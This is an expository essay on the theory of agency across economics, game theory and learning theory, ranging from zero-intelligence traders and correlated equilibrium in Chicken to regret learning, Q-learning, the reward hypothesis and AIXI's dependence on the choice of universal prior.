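Three decades later, a computer experiment seemed to answer Kirzner. In a double auction, buyers call out bids and sellers call out asking prices, and a trade takes place whenever a bid meets an ask. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the human traders with programs that made random offers. They reported that efficiency, the total gain from trade as a share of the largest gain possible, came close to 100% as long as the programs could not buy above their own values or sell below their own costs.

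The idea came out of a course on program trading. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, describes a market with six buyers and six sellers, in which theory predicted a price of $82 to $86. Prices soon settled in the low eighties when students traded by hand. Gode and Sunder then filled the same market with twelve copies of a one-line program. Sellers asked a random price between their cost and $200, and buyers bid a random amount between zero and their value. The programs had no memory and did not learn, but prices still ended near the predicted range. Efficiency was around 99%, virtually the same as for the students, and Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain these results.

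A simpler case shows how random bids can sort buyers. Suppose two buyers bid for one item, which is worth 1 to the first and 0.5 to the second, and the higher bid wins. If each bids at random between zero and the item's value to them, the buyer who values it more wins three times out of four, and the expected gain is 0.875 of the maximum. If both bid at random between 0 and 1, each wins half the time, and the expected gain falls to 0.75 of the maximum. The no-loss rule therefore makes the bids partly reflect how much each buyer values the item, even though neither is trying to win.

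The dispute is about whether the no-loss rule belongs to the market or to the trader. Gode and Sunder called it a budget constraint and treated it as discipline that the market imposes. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that a market can stop a buyer from bidding money she doesn't have, but not from bidding more than the item is worth to her. To prevent that, the organisers would have to know her values and confiscate any spare cash. Refusing every losing trade is therefore a property of the trader, which game theorists call individual rationality. Gjerstad and Shachat have the stronger argument. The programs don't maximise, but each acts on its own cost or value, so it has a minimal preference. Sunder later conceded part of the point, describing the no-loss rule as a very weak form of individual rationality that is hard to tell apart from a constraint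 imposed by the market.

Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that random traders' prices converge. They found that the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for random traders, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for programs that learned in a simple way from past offers. Random traders' prices tend to draw together during a period and scatter again when the next one begins.

The efficiency result also depends on a detail of the auction. In the original design, each trade cancelled all outstanding offers, so the programs kept drawing new random prices. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes this feature and finds that avoiding losses is then not enough for efficiency, but that learning improves efficiency sharply. Good market rules can replace a great deal of intelligence in a trader, but how much depends on the specific rules.

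### Whether the agent has to be a person

Ross (2012), in *The Economic Agent*, argues that economic agents have not been meant to resemble people, at least since Samuelson, though critics often complain that they don't. In the 1870s William Stanley Jevons did have people in mind, or at least the part of a person that enjoys material goods. Later economists dropped the enjoyment and kept only consistent preferences. Ross describes the resulting agent as "a reference point for ascription of a utility function". It could be a firm, a household, a group of neurons, or the population of a whole country, which macroeconomists often model as one agent even though a market can lack any single utility function of its own.

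A person doesn't fit this role well. The standard theory of markets assumes that an agent's preferences never change, so someone whose tastes changed would have to count as a new agent. Psychologists have also found that people reverse their preferences over time and make different choices when the same options are described differently. Ross thinks these findings show that whole people are poor examples of economic agents, not that the concept is faulty. He still wants economists to judge policies by their effects on people, so the agents whose choices they model might not be the people whose welfare matters.

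Ross had made a bolder version of the case in a 2005 book, which argued that parts of a person, such as brain modules or competing short-term and long-term interests, are better economic agents than the person is. He considered insects better still, because they are hard-wired. Davis (2007), in *Review of Economic Theory and Cognitive Science by Don Ross*, accuses him of begging the question. Ross defines an agent as whatever behaves as if it maximises a utility function, so he can't use the utility function to show that these parts were agents to begin with. Davis also asks why the parts should be more stable than people. If people's preferences become unstable when they interact, the preferences of their interacting parts should too.

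This is a serious problem for the definition, and Becker's shoppers make it worse. The average purchases of a large enough crowd fit a utility function, so the crowd seems to qualify as an agent, but the people in it, who each pick at random, do not. Ross might accept this, since he thinks economic agents are mainly useful for modelling aggregates. But then calling something an agent means only that a utility function fits its behaviour, and economists who want to know whether anything is choosing will need another test.

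Ross also proposes testing whether a system keeps itself stable by correcting for changes around it. Davis replies that having fixed preferences isn't the same as correcting for anything. Unlike a thermostat, which corrects for changes in temperature, a list of consistent purchases corrects for nothing, even if a utility function fits it perfectly.

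## The case continued in game theory: agents that reckon with one another

The walker deciding about her umbrella could treat the chance of rain as fixed, because her expectations don't affect the weather. Game theorists study agents whose payoffs depend on one another's choices, so part of each agent's environment is another agent working out what to do. The shop owner and her salesman were already in this position, but their case was easier than one in which both sides choose at once, because she set the bonus first and he only had to respond to it.

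In the game of Chicken, Ann and Ben drive towards each other on a narrow road, and each can swerve or go straight. The table uses the payoffs from Aumann's *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987), with Ann's first in each cell.

| | Ben swerves | Ben goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Ann swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Ann goes straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If Ann's probability that Ben will swerve is q, swerving has an expected utility of 6q + 2(1 − q) and going straight has 7q, so going straight is better when q is above two-thirds. So far, Ann's problem is like the walker's problem with the weather, with two-thirds in place of 30%. But Ann can't get q from a forecast, because Ben's choice depends on how likely he thinks she is to swerve, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on.

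### Equilibrium, and why rationality alone doesn't produce it

In 1950 John Nash proposed looking for a set of policies, one for each player, from which no player gains by departing alone. Chicken has three of these Nash equilibria: Ann goes straight and Ben swerves, Ben goes straight and Ann swerves, or each swerves with probability two-thirds. In the third, each player is indifferent between the two actions and gets 4⅔ on average. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if the players can randomise. Some games have an equilibrium only if they do. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, so whatever the coins show, one player would rather have turned hers over.

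Rational players can still miss an equilibrium. If Ann is confident that Ben will swerve, and he is confident that she will, they both go straight and crash, although each maximises expected utility given their beliefs. This can happen even if each knows that the other is rational. Ann can explain her confidence by supposing that Ben expects her to go straight, and Ben can reason the same way about Ann. Aumann notes that many people will find it circular to argue that Ann should play her part in an equilibrium because Ben will play his, and that he will do so because she will.

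Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, worked out what the players would have to know. If both are rational and each knows what the other will do, their choices form an equilibrium by definition. Usually they know less, so Aumann and Brandenburger treat the two-thirds as a belief. Ben does one definite thing, and two-thirds is the probability Ann assigns to his swerving. They prove that, with two players, these beliefs form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows both sets of payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows what the other believes.

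Suppose Ann thinks Ben might swerve or go straight. She knows he is rational, so both actions must be equally good for him given his belief about her, which requires him to think she will swerve with probability two-thirds. He therefore also thinks she might do either, and by the same reasoning she must think he will swerve with probability two-thirds. Their beliefs are in equilibrium, but their actions need not be, since both could still go straight.

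With three or more players, the conditions are much stronger. The players must also share a common prior, meaning that their probabilities differ only because their information does. And their beliefs must be common knowledge, so that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Aumann and Brandenburger show why with an example in which a third player, Matt, bets on a game of matching pennies between the other two. He can take a sure payoff of 2, or a bet that pays 3 if the pennies match and nothing if they don't. In the only equilibrium, each penny is heads half the time, independently of the other, so the bet is worth 1.5 and he takes the 2. But Matt might think each penny equally likely to be heads and also think they will match three times in four, because his information connects the two players' choices. The bet is then worth 2.25 to him, so he takes it.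 This can happen even though everyone is rational, shares a prior and knows what the others believe, because not everyone knows that everyone knows these beliefs.

These conditions are sufficient for an equilibrium but not necessary, because players can also reach one by accident. Knowing what someone else believes is a demanding condition, though. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows what statistics the salesman has about how customers bargain, but they say they don't want to overemphasize it.

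### Players who don't know whom they face

Ann might not know Ben's payoffs either. John Harsanyi dealt with this in 1967 and 1968 by giving each player a set of possible "types". Each player knows only his own type, which specifies his payoffs and the probabilities he assigns to the other players' types. Those types include beliefs too, so a short list of types can encode an endless series of beliefs about beliefs.

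Suppose Ann thinks there is a 40% chance that Ben is a stubborn type, who prefers going straight whatever she does. Even if she were sure that an ordinary Ben would swerve, her probability that he swerves would be only 60%. This is below two-thirds, so she swerves. An ordinary Ben who knows all this goes straight and gets 7, because she suspects he may be stubborn. If she put the chance that he is stubborn at 30%, this argument would fail, because she could then think him 70% likely to swerve, in which case she would go straight.

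With types, Ann is still the kind of decision-maker Savage described. Her uncertainty about whom she is facing becomes uncertainty about the state of the world, and she maximises expected utility as before.

### Correlated equilibrium

Now suppose a third person draws one of three equally likely cards and gives each driver an instruction privately. If it is the first card, they tell both drivers to swerve. If it is the second, they tell Ann to swerve and Ben to go straight, and if it is the third, they tell Ann to go straight and Ben to swerve. If Ann hears "straight", she knows Ben has heard "swerve", so obeying gives her 7 and disobeying gives her 6. If she hears "swerve", Ben is equally likely to have heard either instruction. Obeying then gives her an average of 4, from 6 and 2, while going straight gives her 3.5, from 7 and 0. She therefore obeys either instruction, and so does Ben.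 Each gets (6 + 2 + 7) / 3, or 5 on average.

No Nash equilibrium, or lottery over the three Nash equilibria, gives both drivers that much. Garrido-Merchán calculates that the best possible signal tells both to swerve half the time and each to swerve alone a quarter of the time, which gives them 5.25 each. If the signal told both to swerve more often, a driver who heard "swerve" would do better by going straight.

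Robert Aumann had introduced this idea, correlated equilibrium, in 1974. It is a probability distribution over the players' combined actions in which no player who learns only their own action can expect to gain by choosing a different one. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' actions are statistically independent.

In 1987 Aumann showed that players can reach a correlated equilibrium without anyone drawing cards. Suppose each player has a prior over states of the world, receives some private information, and always chooses the best action given that information. If all the players have the same prior, the distribution of their actions is a correlated equilibrium. Ann's private information serves as her card. Because she always chooses the best action given what she knows, swerving is at least as good for her as going straight, on average, over the states in which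 she swerves. Likewise, going straight is at least as good as swerving, on average, over the states in which she goes straight. A correlated equilibrium requires only that these conditions hold for every player, and the same argument applies to each of them.

Some theorists had held that an agent can assign probabilities to the weather but not to the choices of a rational opponent, which must be analyzed using an equilibrium instead. Aumann derives the equilibrium from the probabilities, which is good evidence for a shared core. But his states include what every player does, Ann included, whereas Savage's agent can't affect the state. He answers the worry that this removes her freedom by saying that the model describes the situation as seen by an outside observer, who doesn't know what she will choose. Aumann and Brandenburger likewise call their approach descriptive. The theorem therefore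 limits how an observer can consistently describe Ann and Ben together, but gives Ann little guidance on what to do.

### How much depends on the common prior

A driver goes straight only if she thinks the other is at least twice as likely to swerve as not. If Ann and Ben share a prior, "only Ann goes straight" must therefore be at least twice as likely as a crash, and so must "only Ben goes straight", so the probability of a crash is at most one in five. Without a shared prior there is no such limit, because each driver can be almost sure that the other will swerve.

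Aumann gives a more extreme example, a zero-sum game in which both players expect to win 3. He concedes that a theory that allows different priors excludes very little, and he describes the common prior as the only part of his model that doesn't follow automatically from the Bayesian approach. His main argument for it is that probabilities, unlike tastes, are not entirely personal, since it is sensible to ask an expert for a probability but odd to ask an expert what your tastes should be.

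The assumption remains disputed. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls it "controversial", and Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, denies that Bayesian rationality must lead to correlated equilibrium. Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, support Aumann's conclusion with a weaker assumption about priors. They take the principle that nobody should accept bets that are certain to lose and extend it to whole groups.

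To see why that principle might push people towards shared probabilities, suppose Ann thinks rain is 80% likely and Ben thinks it is 40% likely. For 75p, an outsider can sell Ann a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, then buy an identical ticket from Ben for 45p and keep 30p whatever the weather. Yet neither Ann nor Ben has been inconsistent. *Complete Class* objected that a lone walker needn't worry about a bookmaker she will never meet. The objection seems stronger here, because only the pair together is sure to lose, and each expects to gain from their own bet.

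In 1982 Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey argued that Bayesian theory does not specify what one player should expect of another, and that game theorists would have to rely on psychology for this. Aumann replied that they had ignored how players reason about one another's reasoning. But in Chicken, that reasoning narrows down what the players might do only if they start from the same prior, so Kadane and Larkey were closer to right about the theory of individual choice. Equilibrium requires an assumption about how people's beliefs are related, which no axiom about one person's preferences provides.

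### The same equilibria from learning

Players can also reach correlated equilibria without a shared prior, by learning from repeated play. The usual measure is regret, which is how much worse a learner did than the best fixed alternative in hindsight. Over T rounds, Ann's average regret for not always playing action a is

(1/T) × sum over rounds of [her payoff from a against Ben's action − the payoff she got]

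Suppose Ann and Ben play 300 rounds, and each of the three outcomes on the cards occurs 100 times. Ann averages 5. Since Ben swerved in two-thirds of the rounds, she would have averaged only 4⅔ by always swerving or by always going straight, so she has no regret.

The formula gives what Ann would gain, on average over the record of play, by committing in advance to action a. If no player could gain this way, the record is a coarse correlated equilibrium. So when every player's regret shrinks towards zero, the record approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. This follows almost directly from the definitions.

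A full correlated equilibrium requires the players to do well by a stricter measure, swap regret, which compares Ann's record with what she would have got by changing her action only on certain occasions, such as going straight whenever she had swerved. Garrido-Merchán illustrates the difference with two players of rock-paper-scissors who always make the same move as each other, playing each move a third of the time. Every round is a draw. Neither player would have done better by always playing paper, which would have won, lost and drawn equally often. But a player who replaced every rock with paper would have won a third of the rounds and drawn the rest. The record is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated one. The two kinds coincide when two players have only two actions each, as in Chicken.

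Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1997 that players reach the set of correlated equilibria in the long run if they choose the best response to calibrated forecasts of one another's actions. If a player's forecasts are calibrated, the other player swerves in about 70% of the rounds for which she forecast a 70% chance of swerving. In 2000 Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell found a simpler rule that needs no forecasts. A player who has just swerved works out how much higher her average payoff would be if she had gone straight every time she has swerved so far. If it would be higher, she switches with a probability proportional to the difference. Otherwise she swerves again. If everyone follows this rule, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria.

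Hart and Mas-Colell's players have no prior and don't need to know one another's payoffs, yet their record of play fits the description of Aumann's Bayesians. The two match on average, but play in any given round can be far from equilibrium. Regret is also a limited measure of success against someone who adapts. Ann's regret is calculated as if Ben would have made the same moves whatever she did, but if she had always gone straight, he might have learned to swerve.

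### A proof of the minimax theorem

Learning rules with low regret also give a short proof of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann first proved by other means in 1928. Under the theorem, in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, players who can randomise lose nothing by having to announce their odds first. In matching pennies, Ann would lose if she announced "heads", but she can safely announce that she will toss the coin.

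Let v₁ be the most Ann can guarantee herself when she announces first. Let v₂ be what she gets when Ben announces first, choosing his odds to keep her payoff as low as possible, and she then gives her best response. Going second can't hurt her, so v₁ is at most v₂. The theorem is that the two values are equal.

Suppose they play many rounds. Ann uses a rule that drives her average regret towards zero, and in each round Ben sees her current odds and picks the action that is worst for her. She is in effect announcing first, so she averages at most v₁. The frequencies of Ben's actions over all the rounds also form a set of odds. Some fixed action would have earned Ann an average of at least v₂ against those odds, because she can get v₂ even when Ben announces the odds that are worst for her. Her regret is low, so she did almost as well as that action. Her average is therefore at most v₁ and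 at least v₂ minus an amount that shrinks to zero as the rounds go on, so v₁ cannot be lower than v₂. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published a proof along these lines in 1999, which connects game theory to learning theory.

### Strategy without beliefs

Biologists know Chicken as the Hawk–Dove game, in which animals contest food and each inherits a tendency to fight or back down. Let x be the share of doves, which back down, in a large population whose members meet at random. With the payoffs above counted as offspring, a dove averages 2 + 4x and a hawk averages 7x. In the standard model, called the replicator equation, the share of each kind grows in proportion to its advantage over the population average:

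rate of change of x = x × (1 − x) × (2 − 3x)

Doves increase when x is below two-thirds and decrease when it is above, so the population settles at two-thirds doves. This matches Ann and Ben's third Nash equilibrium, but no animal knows that number or chooses anything. The same equation can also describe one agent. Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin showed in 1997 that it approximates how a simple learner's odds of choosing each action change when she tends to repeat actions that have given high payoffs, if she adjusts in small steps.

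If we widened the concept of an agent to include a population, with its mix of hawks and doves as its policy, it would be hard to say what that agent prefers. A population of only doves has an average payoff of 6. If a few hawks appear, they spread, and the average falls to 4⅔. Selection here doesn't maximise the average payoff, and the individual hawks and doves can't change their behaviour.

Equilibrium seems to be a broader concept than agency. The replicator equation needs alternatives, payoffs and a process that favours alternatives with higher payoffs. Choosing by expected utility is one such process and breeding is another. The equations of strategic play can therefore hold in systems without agents, but it would go too far to conclude that there is no coherent concept of agency. If equilibrium is the broader concept, finding a system in equilibrium is weak evidence that it contains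 agents, just as a record of purchases without cycles was weak evidence that a shopper was maximising.

### Which links with reinforcement learning hold

Garrido-Merchán applies his scale of identities, reductions and analogies to dozens of links between games and reinforcement learning, and counts Nash equilibrium among the identities. A learning program can improve its policy by estimating how well each action would do and shifting to the best one, which game theorists call a best response. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies that none of the programs can improve on by taking this step. If there is only one program, a Nash equilibrium is an optimal policy.

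One of his reductions concerns a team of robots that share a reward but each see only their own sensors. Jilles Dibangoye and colleagues proved in 2016 that a planner who knows how the world behaves can turn this into a problem for a single agent. The planner tracks the probabilities of what is true and what each robot has seen, and her "action" is to give each robot a sheet of instructions covering everything it might see. If each of two robots has two actions and ten possible sensor readings, there are 1,024 possible sheets for each robot and over a million pairs of sheets. Unlike the walker with ten possible forecasts, the planner can't choose separately for each reading, because the best instruction for one robot depends on what the other will do, which depends on a reading the first can't see.

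Treating the team as a single agent is only an analogy when there is no planner. Suppose two programs earn a reward whenever they drive on the same side of the road. A single agent in control of both cars could pick either side. But if each program learned with a different partner, one may drive on the left and the other on the right.

Other links fail even though they look natural. A single agent can tell what to do from the long-run value of every action in every situation, and many learning algorithms depend on this. Martin Zinkevich, Amy Greenwald and Michael Littman showed in 2005 that players in a game can't always do the same, even when there are only two and they take turns. They found pairs of games in which each action has the same value in both games but the equilibrium policies differ. Learners also don't reliably find the best equilibrium. In an example that Garrido-Merchán computes,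 two learners who make occasional mistakes can settle on an equilibrium worth 4 to each or a safer one worth 3. As the mistakes become rare, they spend almost all their time at the safer one.

Garrido-Merchán concludes that analogies make up only a "small and precisely delimitable remainder" of the links. That may be right as a count, but a count gives every link equal weight. By his own account, almost all the failures involve trying to treat several agents as one, and they typically appear when the agents learn at the same time. Game theory extends the theory of a single chooser to several agents, which is where these failures occur, so his catalogue supports a shared core much better for one agent than for several.

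One reason learners may not reach a Nash equilibrium is that each knows only their own payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no smooth, deterministic rule based only on current play can lead such learners to an equilibrium in every game, even if they see what the others do. In 2006 they showed that such learners can reach an equilibrium if they remember two rounds and sometimes randomise, provided the game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. The difficulty they found in 2003 comes from divided information rather than a lack of intelligence. Ann and Ben together know both sets of payoffs, which is enough to work out an equilibrium, but neither knows enough alone.

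## The case continued in learning theory: agents that start without a model

Hart and Mas-Colell's players did well by one measure without a prior. Learning theorists look for more results of this kind. They try to prove that a learner will succeed whatever the world is like, even if it starts with incorrect beliefs.

### A learner that predicts but doesn't act

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed such a standard for prediction. Suppose a forecaster has 1,000 candidate rules for predicting rain from the look of the morning sky, and one of them is always right. She takes a random sample of past days and picks any rule that fits them all. She is a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learner if, for any error rate above zero that she is willing to tolerate, a large enough sample makes the chance that her rule exceeds it as small as she wants.

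Say she wants a 99% chance of picking a rule that is wrong on at most 5% of days. A rule that is wrong more often than that has less than a 0.95^m chance of fitting m random days. After 231 days this chance is about 7 in a million, so the chance that any of the bad rules still fits is below 1%. In general, with N rules, a permitted error rate of ε and a permitted chance of failure of δ, she needs a sample of

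m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

This number is the same in every climate, so she doesn't need a prior. She does have to assume that future days will resemble her sample and that one of her rules is right. Without the second assumption, she can still do nearly as well as her best rule, but she needs a larger sample. She only makes predictions, though, which don't affect which days she sees, and her only preference is to be right.

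### Acting without assumptions about the data

An online learner has to keep choosing, and its guarantee holds even if an opponent who knows its method picks the losses. Suppose that each morning the walker chooses one of ten forecasters to follow, and each evening she learns the loss, between 0 and 1, that she would have had from following each of them. Her regret is her total loss minus that of the best single forecaster.

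The obvious policy of following whichever forecaster has the lowest total loss so far can fail badly. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two forecasters. One has losses of ½, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and the other has losses of 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. From the second round onwards, whichever forecaster is leading loses 1 in the next round played. A learner who follows the leader therefore loses almost every round, while either forecaster alone loses only about half the time.

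Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire's Hedge algorithm of 1997, also known as multiplicative weights, avoids this by never committing fully to the leader. The walker starts with equal weights on all N options and picks one at random, with probabilities equal to the weights. After each round she multiplies the weight of every option by

e^(−η × that option's loss)

and rescales the weights so that they add up to one. The learning rate η determines how sharply she reacts. If it is very large, she is back to following the leader.

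To see how much she can lose, consider the total of the weights before any rescaling, starting from 1/N each. If the best option has lost L* altogether, its own weight is e^(−ηL*)/N, so the total can't be lower than that. But in any round where the walker's expected loss is h, the total gets multiplied by at most e^(−ηh + η²/8), by a standard inequality. Her losses therefore can't run far ahead of L* without pushing the total below its minimum. Taking logarithms gives, after T rounds,

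regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

A low learning rate increases the first term because she is slow to abandon bad options, while a high rate increases the second because she overreacts to recent losses. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln N / T), which limits her expected regret to √(T ln N / 2). With 10 options and 1,000 rounds, that is at most about 34, or 0.034 a round. The learning rate is then about 0.136, so a loss of 1 cuts an option's weight by about 13%. Quadrupling the number of rounds doubles the limit on total regret, so the limit per round halves. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a simpler proof whose limit is twice as large. The tighter limit matches the best that any algorithm can guarantee against the worst possible data.

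Bayes' rule is the special case of Hedge in which η is 1 and each forecaster's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If a forecaster gave rain an 80% chance and it rains, Hedge multiplies their weight by 0.8, as Bayes' rule requires. As de Rooij and colleagues note, the weights are then the probabilities that a Bayesian would assign to the forecasters. In Garrido-Merchán's terms, this link is an identity. With other losses, the walker can use the same formula without thinking that any forecaster is "true", and her weights only measure how well each has done.

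This protection leads to more regret when the data are easy. If the losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution and one option is better on average than the rest, the regret from following the leader stops growing, while the regret from standard versions of Hedge typically keeps growing. De Rooij and colleagues reduce this disadvantage with an algorithm that alternates between the two methods, and prove that its regret is never more than a constant factor worse than either method's guarantee. A learner can therefore guard against the worst case without doing much worse on easy data.

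### Learning from the consequences of one's own actions

Every evening, the walker learned how badly she would have done by following each of the ten forecasters. In reinforcement learning, the agent usually sees only the results of the action it took, and that action can change the situation it faces next. At each step, the agent acts and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward.

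The standard model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a reward for each step. The agent can see the current state, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on that state and the agent's action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Garrido-Merchán gives an example with three cells in a corridor, left, middle and right. A step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Entering the right-hand cell earns a reward of 1 and ends the task, and γ is 0.9. To choose well, the agent needs to know the value of each state s, meaning the expected discounted reward from there onwards under the best policy. Richard Bellman's equation defines these values in terms of one another:

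V(s) = highest, over actions a, of the sum over next states s′ of P(s′, given s and a) × [reward + γ × V(s′)]

From the middle cell, stepping right succeeds and earns 1 with probability 0.8. With probability 0.2 the agent stays there and faces the same problem one step later. So V(middle) = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V(middle), which gives about 0.976. The same calculation gives 0.857 for the left-hand cell. There the agent doesn't have to plan the whole journey, because the value of the middle cell already sums up what can happen after it.

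With many states, there are too many equations to solve by hand. Instead, one can guess zero for every value, put the guesses into the right-hand side of each equation to get better ones, and repeat. For the middle cell, this gives 0.8, then 0.944, then 0.970. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge on the right values wherever they start.

That method requires knowing the probabilities. In 1989 Christopher Watkins proposed Q-learning, which doesn't. The agent keeps a score for each action in each state, and after each step it moves that action's score part of the way towards the reward it received plus γ times the best score in the next state. Suppose all scores start at zero and each adjustment goes halfway. If the agent's first step from the middle cell succeeds, the score for stepping right becomes 0.5. If it later tries again and slips, the score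 falls to 0.475, halfway between 0.5 and 0.9 × 0.5. In a finite Markov decision process the scores converge on the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and shrinks its adjustments at a suitable rate. The agent can therefore learn the best policy without assigning a probability to anything.

### Whether rewards can express every goal

The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that any goal can be treated as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) derives the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

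They treat a goal as a ranking of lotteries whose outcomes are whole histories of observations and actions. If the ranking satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, every history has a utility, and one can define the reward for each step as the change in utility it causes. But this reward may depend on everything that happened earlier, so calculating it could require a perfect memory. For a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues need one more axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Take any two futures, A and B, and put the same step t before each. The difference in value between "t, then A" and "t, then B" must be γ(t) times the difference between A and B, where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. They prove that a ranking satisfies all five axioms if and only if its utilities have the form

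u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

for every step t and later history h. This is the sum of rewards in Bellman's equation, except that the discount can vary from step to step.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had used a simpler condition, that preferences be "memoryless", meaning that putting the same step before two futures never changes which is better. Bowling and colleagues show that their axiom is equivalent to this condition if γ(t) can be greater than 1.

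A taste for variety violates it. Suppose the walker has two walks to take and wants one by the river and one in the park, in either order. She then prefers the river after the park, and the park after the river. To meet the condition, she would have to prefer each to the other when no walk comes before, which is impossible. Including the previous walk in the state solves the problem, because the reward for the latest step can then depend on it.

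Some goals fail the original axioms as well. Suppose a delivery company wants to deliver as many parcels as possible while using no more than 10 litres of fuel a day on average. Plan A delivers 40 parcels on 9 litres, and plan B delivers 100 on 11. The company prefers A, because B breaks the limit. Now suppose it tosses a coin each morning and keeps the van in the depot on tails. Plan A then averages 20 parcels on 4.5 litres and plan B averages 50 on 5.5, so the company prefers B. This reversal violates the independence axiom, so no reward function captures the company's goal. Bowling and colleagues show that constrained goals can violate continuity too. They present their result as an account of what the hypothesis requires, not as a simple verdict for or against it. But a fuel limit seems an ordinary thing to want, so rewards probably can't express everything people mean by a goal.

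The rewards also don't have to express the agent's own preferences. Bowling and colleagues extend the theorem to the usual engineering setup, in which a designer has the preferences and sends rewards to a separate learner. The learner maximises a number that someone else set, like the salesman with his bonus.

### A prior over every program

A Markov decision process still restricts what the world can be like. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a method of prediction that covers any pattern a computer could produce. Imagine tossing a coin to write a program, one bit at a time, for a universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program. The chance of writing a particular 20-bit program is 2^(−20), or about one in a million. The prior probability that the data will begin with the string x is then

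M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

Short programs get most of the weight, which makes precise the rule that simpler explanations are more probable. To predict the next bit, one discards the programs whose output contradicts the data so far, then compares the total weight of the remaining programs that output 0 next with the total weight of those that output 1.

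If the true pattern comes from a 20-bit program, this method makes at most 20 mistakes, however long the data continue. The total weight starts at no more than 1, and each mistake removes at least half of what is left, because the wrong bit had at least as much weight as the right one. A 21st mistake would leave less weight than the true program has by itself, which is impossible. Savage's agent had to list the possible states in advance, with no rule for choosing them. Solomonoff's list includes every computable pattern, although no program can calculate M exactly.

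The length of a program depends on the machine it runs on, but this hardly matters for prediction. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that switching machines changes the length of the shortest program for any data by at most a constant, so the limit on mistakes also changes by at most a constant.

Solomonoff's method only predicts. When a commenter gave Wyeth a long list of things and asked which were agents, he said this kind of predictor "sort of" was, because it learns but doesn't plan. He said yes to AIXI without qualification.

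### AIXI and the measurement of intelligence

Marcus Hutter defined AIXI in 2000 by combining a prior like Solomonoff's with expected utility maximisation. One can write the definition as

AIXI = the policy π with the highest sum, over environments ν, of 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν)

Each ν is a possible environment, which gives probabilities for the next observation and reward after any history of actions. The sum covers every environment whose probabilities a program can at least approximate from below. K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν, so 2^(−K(ν)) is its prior weight. V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward that π would earn in ν, on a scale from 0 to 1. The walker did the same calculation when she averaged her utilities over two kinds of weather. AIXI is Savage's chooser with a universal prior instead of a personal one and rewards as its utilities.

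Suppose an agent has two buttons. A 10-bit program describes a world where only the left button gives a reward, and a 13-bit program describes one where only the right button does. The first world has 2³, or eight, times the weight of the second, so if these were the only possibilities, AIXI would press left. If it got no reward, it would switch to the right. The formula has no separate updating step because, as with the walker's forecast, the best complete policy already specifies what to do after each observation. AIXI is not computable, and it is not part of any world it considers.

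In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter used the same sum to measure intelligence, which they understood as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A policy's score is its average reward over all environments, weighted by 2^(−K(ν)), so AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition. The lowest score goes to a policy that minimises reward, although this takes as much foresight as AIXI has. A low score can therefore reflect either unusual goals or a lack of ability. Leike and Hutter also prove that a computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. It only has to store enough of AIXI's early actions in a table and then repeat a single action forever, because discounting makes the later rewards almost worthless. Such a policy would score well without reasoning, like the walker who followed the card on her door.

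### How the choice of machine can decide everything

Leike and Hutter's main result is that AIXI, unlike Solomonoff's predictor, is not protected against a bad choice of universal machine. They take any computable policy, such as always pressing the left button, and construct an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. They then choose a universal machine on which this environment has a very short program. They call the resulting prior "dogmatic".

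Suppose the prior gives the punishing environment about 99% of the weight and the ordinary mixture of environments the other 1%. While the agent follows the policy, both produce the same observations, so no evidence can shift the weights. If the agent departs from the policy, its expected reward is at most about 0.01, because it gets nothing in the punishing environment and at most 1 otherwise. AIXI therefore follows the policy as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.01 from doing so. In a task that rewards correct predictions, it could keep getting only one bit in three right, even though random guessing would get half right.

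The bad machine can be like the ordinary one in most ways. In this example, programs written for the ordinary machine would need to be only about seven bits longer on the bad one. A Solomonoff predictor using the bad machine could therefore make about seven more mistakes. The predictor receives the next bit whether or not it guessed correctly, but AIXI never observes what would have happened if it had pressed the other button.

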